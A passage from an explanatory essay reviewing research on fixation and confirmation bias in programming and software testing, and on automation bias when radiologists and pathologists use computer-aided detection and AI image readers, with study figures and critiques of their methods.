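These 57 developers had used Python for an average of 25 months, compared with 37 months for the others. As in chess, the more experienced people seemed less prone to the effect.

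At least a week later, 39 of the 57 completed the main experiment. They had ten minutes and were told that nobody would check their code for correctness, but that it should be as efficient as possible. They solved four problems like those in the first task, then four more with the same structure but new wording and data. A control group went straight from the first set to the second. For a second group, the editor switched from light to dark colours or the reverse between the sets. A third group got the same switch and was also told to forget the earlier problems, which had supposedly been a warm-up.

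Both methods came from laboratory work on simpler puzzles. In some water-jug experiments, a dramatic change of background had weakened the habit, perhaps because it made people treat the next problem as new. In other experiments, people had relied less on an old solution after being told to forget it.

Neither method moved any of the 29 programmers in the two treated groups from a common solution to the recommended one, while two people in the control group made that switch. The treatments had no clear effect on how long people took, and participants rated the colour change 0.97 out of 5 for helpfulness. With a sample this small, the treatments could still work on up to about one person in ten, but the result is no evidence that they do.

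Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the colour change was too mild. They kept it mild because programmers wouldn't want to work in an editor full of bright photographs. They also note that the advantages of the recommended code may not have been obvious to everyone. One participant considered a more compact version but thought it would be harder to understand when looking for errors.

The experiment therefore shows that programmers often keep to familiar code when asked for efficient code, but not that the familiar code stopped them from thinking of anything better. Ticking a function on a list takes less knowledge than remembering it while writing code. The chess researchers showed that the first idea was to blame by removing it, after which the same players succeeded. The programming experiment never removed the familiar solution. That solution was also always correct, because the researchers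 chose to study matters of style, reasoning that code which still runs more easily becomes a habit. The experiment therefore did not test whether programmers miss bugs.

### Tests that are meant to pass

Expectation affects checking more directly when it determines which tests people run. Suppose a program's specification, the document describing what it should do, requires a phone-number field to accept digits. A positive test enters digits to confirm that the field accepts them. A negative test tries something the specification doesn't mention, such as a plus sign. Both can reveal a bug, but a tester who runs only positive tests won't learn what happens when a customer enters an international number that starts with a plus sign.

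*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people tended to test only what the specification explicitly said the software should do. Expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency only partly. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) found about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they made one up and mostly tested whether the program met it. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), which also had testers talk aloud as they worked, concluded that the specification largely determines which possibilities testers think of.

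The tests that programmers leave out can be the most useful. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (Causevic, Shukla and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with volunteers at the Indian software company Infosys. Only 29% of the tests the volunteers wrote were negative, but these revealed 71% of the defects found. On average, a negative test therefore revealed about six times as many defects as a positive one.

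Part of that gap may arise because some volunteers used test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test and then writes code to pass it. Code written to pass the positive tests should have few defects left for those tests to find. Testers still need positive tests, because a program that fails at its specified job is useless however well it handles odd input.

Testers can choose positive tests for reasons other than a belief that the program works. Like the radiologists told to mark lung nodules, they may think that checking the program against the specification is their whole job. A negative test also takes more effort, because the tester has to decide what the program should do in a case the specification leaves open.

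If effort is part of the reason, testers in a hurry should write relatively fewer negative tests. An experiment with 42 master's students in Oulu, Finland, found no such effect. Half the students had 30 minutes to design tests for a music application and half had 60, and both groups strongly favoured tests that followed the specification. Salman, Turhan and colleagues then repeated the experiment three times in *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023). When they combined the results of all four experiments, time pressure did increase the preference for tests that followed the specification.

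Having a language model write the tests may not solve the problem. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that GPT-4, now an old model, had a similar bias when it designed tests from a specification. It proposes having several AI agents work together to counter the bias.

### Fixation on requirements, examples and AI suggestions

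The wording of a request can also narrow what designers think of. In *Requirements fixation* (2014), 42 people produced designs from a list of things a client wanted. The list was headed "requirements" for one randomly chosen group and "ideas" for the other. Judges found the requirements group's designs less original (Mann-Whitney U = 116.5, p = 0.004). If the groups were equal in size, a design from the requirements group would be judged more original than one from the ideas group about 26% of the time, versus 50% if the wording made no difference.

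That is a sizeable effect, but a more original design is not necessarily better. A designer who treats a requirement as binding may be doing what the client wants. Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) also point out in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* that such experiments show that wording affects creativity but don't establish how.

People can copy the faults in an example they have seen. *Studying design fixation with a computer based task* describes a well-known approach that Jansson and Smith introduced in 1991. Researchers show designers an example solution with deliberate flaws, such as a feature that contradicts the brief, and count how often the flaws reappear in the designers' own work. Designers repeat them, apparently without meaning to. These were engineering designs, so the result may not carry over to code, where a copied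 flaw may make a program fail as soon as someone runs it.

An AI coding assistant often provides an example solution before the programmer has thought of one. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on whether programmers adopt AI-written JavaScript, had participants attempt each problem before they saw the AI's answer. The researchers added this step because many people in the pilot tests had copied the answer without fully understanding the question. This copying is not quite fixation, because people who never considered the problem had no solution of their own in mind for the AI's answer to displace.

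*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes behaviour that looks more like a mental set. When an AI-suggested fix failed, some programmers kept submitting small variations of it without reasoning about the cause. Another participant received several suggested fixes and tried them one by one, but gave up before reaching the correct one. These are individual observations, and programmers also tinker with failed fixes they wrote themselves.

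Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in their paper *ChatGPT*, watched ten advanced student developers extend a large program, five with an AI tool and five without. They identified 25 kinds of problem-solving behaviour, all of which occurred in both groups. When developers got stuck, the AI sometimes helped and sometimes hindered them. The study is too small to show whether AI made any of these behaviours more or less common.

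AI suggestions might even loosen a fixed idea. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), people adjusted a design's settings with help from an AI system. One participant said it suggested "surprising combinations" within a range they had already explored, some of which gave the best results. The researchers conclude that surprising suggestions can reduce fixation, but their evidence for this is participants' comments, and the task was not programming.

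The evidence on whether AI suggestions cause fixation is therefore limited and provides no effect size. A proper test would give some programmers a workable but inferior AI suggestion and others none, and count how many in each group find the better solution.

### Whether one reviewer's comment blinds the next

Before a change goes into a shared program, other developers usually read and comment on it. In most review tools, each reviewer can see earlier comments straight away. If a first idea directs attention in code review as it does in chess, a comment about one bug should help the next reviewer find similar bugs but cause them to miss different ones.

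Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, predicted both effects and tested them on 85 developers, most of them professional programmers. Each developer reviewed one of two short Java programs, each with three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. A randomly chosen half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible as quickly as possible, and recorded who found the other two.

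One type was a null bug, where the program crashes because a value it needs is missing. The other was a corner-case bug, where the program returns a wrong answer for an unusual input. In the first program, the null bugs involved values passed in from another part of the software. Reviewers rarely check those values because they expect the other part to have checked them already.

| Program and remaining bug | Found it after seeing the comment | Found it without a comment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
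|---|---|---|---|
| First program: null bug, same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.2 (2.2 to 67.9) |
| First program: corner-case bug, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Second program: corner-case bug, same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
| Second program: null bug, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

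The odds of finding a bug are the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who missed it. An odds ratio above 1 means that reviewers who saw the comment were more likely to find the bug. Only the first row shows a clear difference. In that row, the comment multiplied the odds by about 12 and the share of reviewers who found the bug by about five.

The results do not clearly support the prediction that a comment makes reviewers miss other bugs. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and that they found no reason to hide them from later reviewers. They add that a much larger experiment with the same proportions would find only a trivial harm. This is true of the second program but not of the first, where 33% of reviewers who saw a comment missed the other bug, compared with 18% of those who saw none. Across both programs, 63% of reviewers who saw a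 comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of the rest. By a rough calculation, the true effect could range from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of 11.

The reviewers' explanations don't establish whether the comment affected which bugs they found. Some who saw the corner-case comment said they missed the null bug because they were concentrating on corner cases. But reviewers who saw no comment missed that bug nearly as often, so the comment may not have been the reason. Half of those who found the second corner-case bug after seeing the comment said the comment had influenced them extremely, although it had no clear effect on how many reviewers found that bug.

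The null bug in the first program is better evidence that expectation causes misses. Without a comment, 15 of 17 reviewers (88%) missed it, and some explained that they generally assume the values passed to them are valid. A single comment about a similar bug reduced the share who missed it to 38%. Reviewers were randomly assigned to see the comment or not, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the drop. The comment may have taught some reviewers that the value could be missing, in which case the misses in the other group came partly from not knowing this. It may also have made reviewers more likely to object to safe values, but false alarms were not reported.

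## How a computer aid that marks nothing hides a cancer

A comment about one bug helped code reviewers find another of the same type. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which US regulators approved for mammography in 1998, gives radiologists similar prompts. It marks places on a mammogram that might show cancer, for instance with an asterisk on a possible lump and a triangle on a possible cluster of calcium specks.

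*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of these tools, describes the usual procedure. The reader was supposed to examine the films and form an opinion, then switch on the marks and look again at any marked place they had passed over. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. A mark could draw attention to something new, but a missing mark was never meant to change the reader's mind. The label of R2 ImageChecker, then the leading system, warned that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" that the device had failed to mark.

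If readers had always followed this rule, CAD could not have made them miss a cancer they would have found alone, so it was an attractive substitute for a second human reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) notes that two readers detect more small breast cancers than one, but many clinics could not afford two.

In one evaluation the software marked about 90% of cancers. Its designers achieved this by accepting many false marks, and in one study it put an average of two marks on each woman's films. When the aid leaves a real abnormality unmarked, or marks only the wrong place, the failure is called false-negative prompting. If the reader then misses a cancer they would have found without the aid, this is automation bias, which means relying too much on an automated aid, either by missing what it omits or by accepting its errors.

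### Why an unmarked film seems normal

Readers soon learn that most marks are false alarms, so a film without marks can give them more information than a film with marks. Suppose the software puts at least one mark on 90% of films with cancer and on 70% of healthy ones. Films with cancer are then about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely as healthy ones to be marked, so finding a mark hardly changes the odds of cancer. They are only one third (0.1/0.3) as likely to be unmarked, so finding no marks cuts the odds to a third.

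A reader who takes this into account should want more evidence before recalling a woman whose film has no marks, just as a searcher should when targets are rare. In the standard signal detection model, if the odds of cancer fall to a third of their previous value, the best criterion rises by ln 3 / d′, which is about 0.55 for a reader with d′ = 2. If the criterion was 0 before, the reader now catches 67% of the cancers on unmarked films instead of 84%.

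But the calculation assumes that the software misses cancers at random. If it mostly misses faint ones, the lack of a mark is weak evidence that a faint spot isn't cancer, because the software would probably have left it unmarked either way. Readers are also most likely to want a second opinion on faint spots.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways the absence of marks could cause readers to miss cancers. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, which would cause search errors. They may also notice a doubtful spot but dismiss it because the software has not marked it, which would be a decision error. In one observational study, a reader said of a marked film that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Other readers in that study used the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. They were treating CAD as a diagnostic aid, although it was only supposed to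 point out places to look.

A reader could follow the label and still miss more cancers. Someone who knows that the marks are coming may form a first opinion less cautiously and let a doubtful spot pass for the moment, believing the software will mark it if it matters. If no mark appears, the first opinion stands. The reader has never changed a decision because of a missing mark, but would have recalled the woman without the software.

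### Unmarked cancers are also harder to see

Readers recall a much smaller share of women whose cancer CAD fails to mark. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, eight experienced British readers reread films from 1996 with CAD. The sample included 315 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it, and 861 healthy women. Readers recalled 97 of the 119 women whose cancer CAD had marked (82%), but 29 of the 193 whose cancer it had not (15%).

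The missing marks cannot account for all of this gap of 67 percentage points, because readers would have recalled far fewer of the women with unmarked cancers even if the marks had no influence. The software had marked 94% of the cancers that the original screening found, but only 17% of those that came to light later. Nearly all the unmarked cancers were therefore ones that two human readers had passed over in 1996 without CAD. Some may have been barely visible or invisible then.

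The same figures show that CAD put no marks on 36% of the films from healthy women and 35% of the films from women with cancer. Although an unmarked film was good evidence against the kind of cancer that screening usually finds, it was no evidence against the kind that screening usually misses.

To separate the effect of a missing mark from the difficulty of the cancer, researchers need people to read the same films without CAD.

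### The same films with and without CAD

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made such a comparison, although they had not planned to. An earlier British trial had asked 50 film readers to judge 180 women's mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. It found that CAD had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers detected or how many healthy women they recalled. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know how often readers miss a cancer when the software has failed to mark it, but the trial included only about 16 such cancers.

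The researchers therefore put together a new set of films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of these cases, marked only other places in 11 and marked nothing in 9. It had therefore missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the earlier trial. The researchers didn't tell the readers about the higher miss rate. To keep them from noticing it, they kept the number of films, the number of correctly marked cancers and the share of healthy films with false marks close to those in the trial.

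Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the new set with CAD. Twelve were radiologists, seven were radiographers (staff who take X-rays) trained in reading mammograms, and one was a doctor specialising in breast disease. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they recruited another 19 readers to judge the same films without CAD. These readers recalled 68%.

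| Films | Number | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The readers without CAD saw no marks, so for them the rows only group the films by what the software had done. Even these readers found the unmarked cancers hardest, which confirms that difficulty explains much of the low recall in such studies. But they still recalled more than twice as many of the unmarked cancers as the readers with CAD did.

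Some of these cancers may have been impossible to detect. Six of the most experienced readers from the second group looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on the films. When those cancers were excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the women with entirely unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. For cancers marked only in the wrong place, the figures were 55% with CAD and 67% without. The differences remained statistically significant, but only five entirely unmarked cancers were left.

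A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with CAD also recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, and fewer healthy women, so its readers may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

When converted with the z function from the first section, recall rates in the CAD group were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations lower for correctly marked cancers, wrongly marked cancers and both kinds of healthy film. For unmarked cancers they were 0.7 lower, or about 0.5 if the probably invisible cancers are left out. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain roughly half or more of the loss on unmarked cancers. That reluctance may have come from differences between the groups, or from readers knowing the marks were coming, which may make their first opinions less cautious. Better qualifications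 probably don't explain the second group's success, since only 6 of its 19 members were radiologists.

The readers in the CAD group apparently expected the software to perform as it had when they used it before, but it no longer did. Of the ten readers (out of 20) who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. They had no reason to look harder, like the reviewer who expects a reliable source and gets an unreliable one.

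Two other studies, both summarised by Alberdi and colleagues, avoid the problem of different groups because the same radiologists read under every condition. Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks of varying accuracy. The radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms, once with CAD and once without. With CAD, they detected more of the visible cancers it marked but fewer of those it didn't mark.

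### Tracing the marks to individual spots

The earlier British trial also had the same people read with and without CAD, and found no average effect. One explanation was that readers ignored the marks because so many were false. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) tested this using the paper forms on which the readers had drawn the suspicious spots. An expert radiologist had identified 82 signs of cancer in 45 of the women. The analysis left out 14 women whose cancers were so obvious that all 50 readers had recalled them both times.

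CAD had correctly marked 48 of the 82 signs. When readers could see the marks, they judged these 48 signs suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often than without them, and the other 34 signs 3.7 points less often. The readers had therefore not ignored the marks, but because more signs were marked than unmarked, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. The average change was −0.4 points, which chance could easily explain.

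This is better evidence that missing marks cause readers to miss cancers than the 2004 comparison is, because differences between groups of readers can't explain it. It also suggests a much smaller effect. In the 2004 study, the share of women with unmarked cancers whom readers recalled was 25 percentage points lower with CAD. The two figures are hard to compare, because one counts spots and the other counts women, and because the 2004 films were chosen to include many CAD failures. But a typical loss of a few points seems more plausible for ordinary use than a loss of 25.

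False marks also affected the readers. They judged a harmless spot suspicious 4.9 points more often when they could see a mark on it.

The forms also revealed a problem with counting recalls. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall one of these 45 women, the reader had picked out a harmless spot and not the cancer. Such a recall counts as correct in the statistics, but the further tests might concentrate on the wrong part of the breast. This may also have happened in the 2004 study, where two women had cancers that some of the experienced readers could not see even with a magnifying glass. No reader with CAD recalled either woman. Without CAD, six readers recalled one and four recalled the other, perhaps because of something else on the films.

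### Readers who gained and readers who lost

The average can also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used data from the same trial to ask who benefited from CAD and on which cancers. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's ability, also without CAD, as

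ability = detection rate − false-alarm rate

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

With CAD, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had found about 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so CAD seems to have eliminated their advantage.

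The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help. When CAD fails to mark a hard cancer, it can do more harm to a strong reader who might have found it than to a weaker reader who would have missed it anyway. Alberdi and colleagues describe a similar result for spelling and grammar checkers, where errors the software failed to flag did more harm to people with better verbal skills.

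There are good reasons to be cautious about the loss among the best readers. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects lay, which makes differences look larger, and one group had only six members. They also identified the best readers by their results without CAD, and some of those readers were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse in any other. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this luck affected the result much, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to their detection rate.

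The 2008 analysis partly answers this objection, because it ranked readers by their average results with and without CAD. The top 10% to 20% still seemed to do worse with CAD on moderately difficult signs of cancer. But the software had marked these signs correctly, so missing marks can't explain the result. The correct marks may have looked false because they were surrounded by obviously false ones.

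CAD helped both specialists and trainees in another test. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 7 breast radiologists and 13 radiologists in training read 100 sets of images. With CAD, the specialists' detection rate rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and the trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%. Whether CAD helps specialists probably depends on how many of the cancers the software fails to mark.

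### When the average improves but some patients do worse

An aid can reduce the total number of misses while increasing them among the patients whose cancers it fails to mark. In an invented example, 1,000 women have cancer, and computer-aided detection (CAD) marks 800 of the cancers and leaves 200 unmarked. The unmarked cancers are harder to see, so readers working alone miss 100 of those 200 but only 150 of the other 800. With CAD, readers miss fewer of the marked cancers and more of the unmarked ones.

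| Cancers | Number | Missed without CAD | Missed with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 800 | 150 (18.75%) | 80 (10%) |
| Unmarked | 200 | 100 (50%) | 130 (65%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 210 (21%) |

With CAD, the overall miss rate falls from 25% to 21%, so readers find 40 more cancers. But they miss 30 more of the unmarked cancers than they would without it. Unmarked cancers now make up 62% of all misses, up from 40%. A study that reported only the overall rate would show the average benefit but not the additional misses among unmarked cancers.

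In this example, CAD prevents 16% of misses, although it can mark 150 of the 250 cancers that radiologists missed, or 60%. Some early evaluations of CAD counted how many missed cancers the software could mark. That count overstates the benefit because readers dismiss some of the correct marks and also miss cancers they would have found without the software. If missing marks had no effect on readers, the overall miss rate would fall from 25% to 18%. It falls only to 21%, so false-negative prompting cancels three of the seven points that CAD could have gained.

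The result also depends on how often the software fails. In general,

overall miss rate = u × (miss rate for unmarked cancers) + (1 − u) × (miss rate for marked cancers)

where u is the share of cancers that CAD leaves unmarked. With the miss rates in the table, CAD reduces misses if u is below about 37% and increases them if u is higher. A trial with mostly easy cancers could therefore find a benefit, and a trial with mostly hard ones could find harm, although the readers and the software were the same. This may be one reason why studies of CAD have disagreed so much.

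### What happened in screening clinics

Clinics adopted CAD long before the disagreement was settled. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists in the United States used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

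Joshua Fenton led one of the largest early studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice, published in 2007. It covered more than 222,000 women screened at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. Afterwards, their radiologists recalled 12.8% of the women without cancer, up from 9.8%, and the rate of biopsies (tests of tissue samples) rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected went from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, and chance could explain the increase.

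These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 before and after, while the criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The radiologists at these facilities seem to have become more willing to recall women but no better at telling who had cancer. Overall accuracy was lower with CAD in a separate comparison across all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences among patients and among radiologists.

A laboratory test shows the same pattern more clearly. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier films from women whose cancers had appeared between screenings, mixed with films from healthy women. CAD raised their detection rate from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. By the formulas in the first section, d′ was about 0.5 both times and the criterion dropped from 0.71 to 0.45, which means the readers became more willing to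 recall women. The readers in the 2004 study had become less willing. Readers may recall more readily when the aid makes many false marks and less readily when it leaves many cancers unmarked.

Some evidence from practice favored CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported in 2008 that Gromet's team had found a higher detection rate with CAD and only a small increase in recalls. But a 2011 study by Fenton's team again found more recalls and no gain in detection, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

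Early studies of CAD used film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to use the software. Lehman and colleagues later studied digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009 and still found no benefit. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and their false-alarm rates were 8.4% and 8.6%. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

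Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This fits the idea that CAD causes misses, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it is a subgroup result. The mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and most of these radiologists used CAD for nearly all their readings, so the rate without it is based on far fewer cancers. The study also did not record which cancers the software had marked, so it can't show whether the additional misses were among the unmarked ones, as they would be if false-negative prompting caused them.

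The number of false marks may explain why success in the laboratory did not carry over to clinics. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help a radiologist find one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark. Test sets in which a third or half of the women have cancer give radiologists much less practice in dismissing marks.

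These results apply to older CAD, not to today's AI image readers. By 2015, CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on Lehman's study, Fenton urged Congress to stop Medicare from paying for it.

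## How wrong output from AI image readers sways specialists

CAD marks mainly showed readers where to look. Newer AI systems often also give a judgement, such as a suspicion score for each region, a diagnostic category for the whole examination, or an estimate of how many cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. A reader can accept that judgement without forming their own.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid has not flagged it. In an error of commission, the person accepts an incorrect output without examining it critically.

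An error of commission can lead to a false alarm, as when a radiologist accepts a false mark on a healthy breast, or to a miss, as when a radiologist accepts a very low suspicion score for a cancer. CAD never rated a breast as healthy, so it caused misses mainly by leaving cancers unmarked. An AI system that also gives scores or categories can cause misses either by leaving a cancer unmarked or by rating it as low suspicion.

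### Accepting the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how readily radiologists accept a wrong answer. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

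| Radiologists | Number | Chose the correct category when the suggestion was right | Chose it when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they chose the correct category for only five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions.

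The wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop, because the table compares different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which make false alarms more likely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that AI systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on these readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

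In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, so differences between images can't explain the results. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers from the AI's errors.

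Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to a summary in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. People may defer to human advice just as readily. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

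### How far an AI estimate moves an expert's own

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image of tissue. Pathologists usually do this by eye, because counting takes too long. The estimate matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA. If a sample contains fewer tumour cells than the pathologist estimated, the test can give a false negative result.

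Each expert first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

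The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right or where the expert had already been wrong alone. However, people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 estimates may have crossed the 25% line by chance.

In another 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side of the line to the right one after seeing a correct AI estimate. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

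Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a person's later estimate, and it can occur without any change of verdict. Researchers often measure it as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. All three estimates are above 25%, so this change would not count as automation bias.

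Rosbach and colleagues adjusted this ratio so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.51. In their statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. These weights do not in themselves indicate error, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible.

Both methods may overstate the AI's influence. The adjusted ratio counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate. In the model, an expert who ignored the AI but judged the image better the second time would often seem to have followed it, because moving towards the truth also means moving towards an accurate AI estimate. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own, which suggests it did influence them.

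Automation bias was no more common with the countdown than without it, with 19 cases in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the errors varied so widely that chance could explain the difference. The evidence that time pressure increased anchoring is stronger. The average ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

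More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The reliance ratio fell by about 0.06 with each step on a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI's help, so confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor sign that the expert has checked it.

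### Cancers that the AI fails to mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that displayed any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it.

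Unlike in the 2004 CAD comparison, the same people read the same images both times, so differences between groups of readers can't explain the drop. But every reader worked without AI first, and they seem to have recalled fewer women in general the second time. Of the 14 healthy mammograms in the set that had false AI marks, the median share that readers passed as healthy rose from 21% to 39%.

The z-transformed recall rate fell by about 0.8 standard deviations for the cancers the AI had missed and by about 0.5 for the falsely marked healthy mammograms. A general rise in the criterion for recall could therefore account for more than half of the drop for the missed cancers, although this estimate is rough because it uses median rates.

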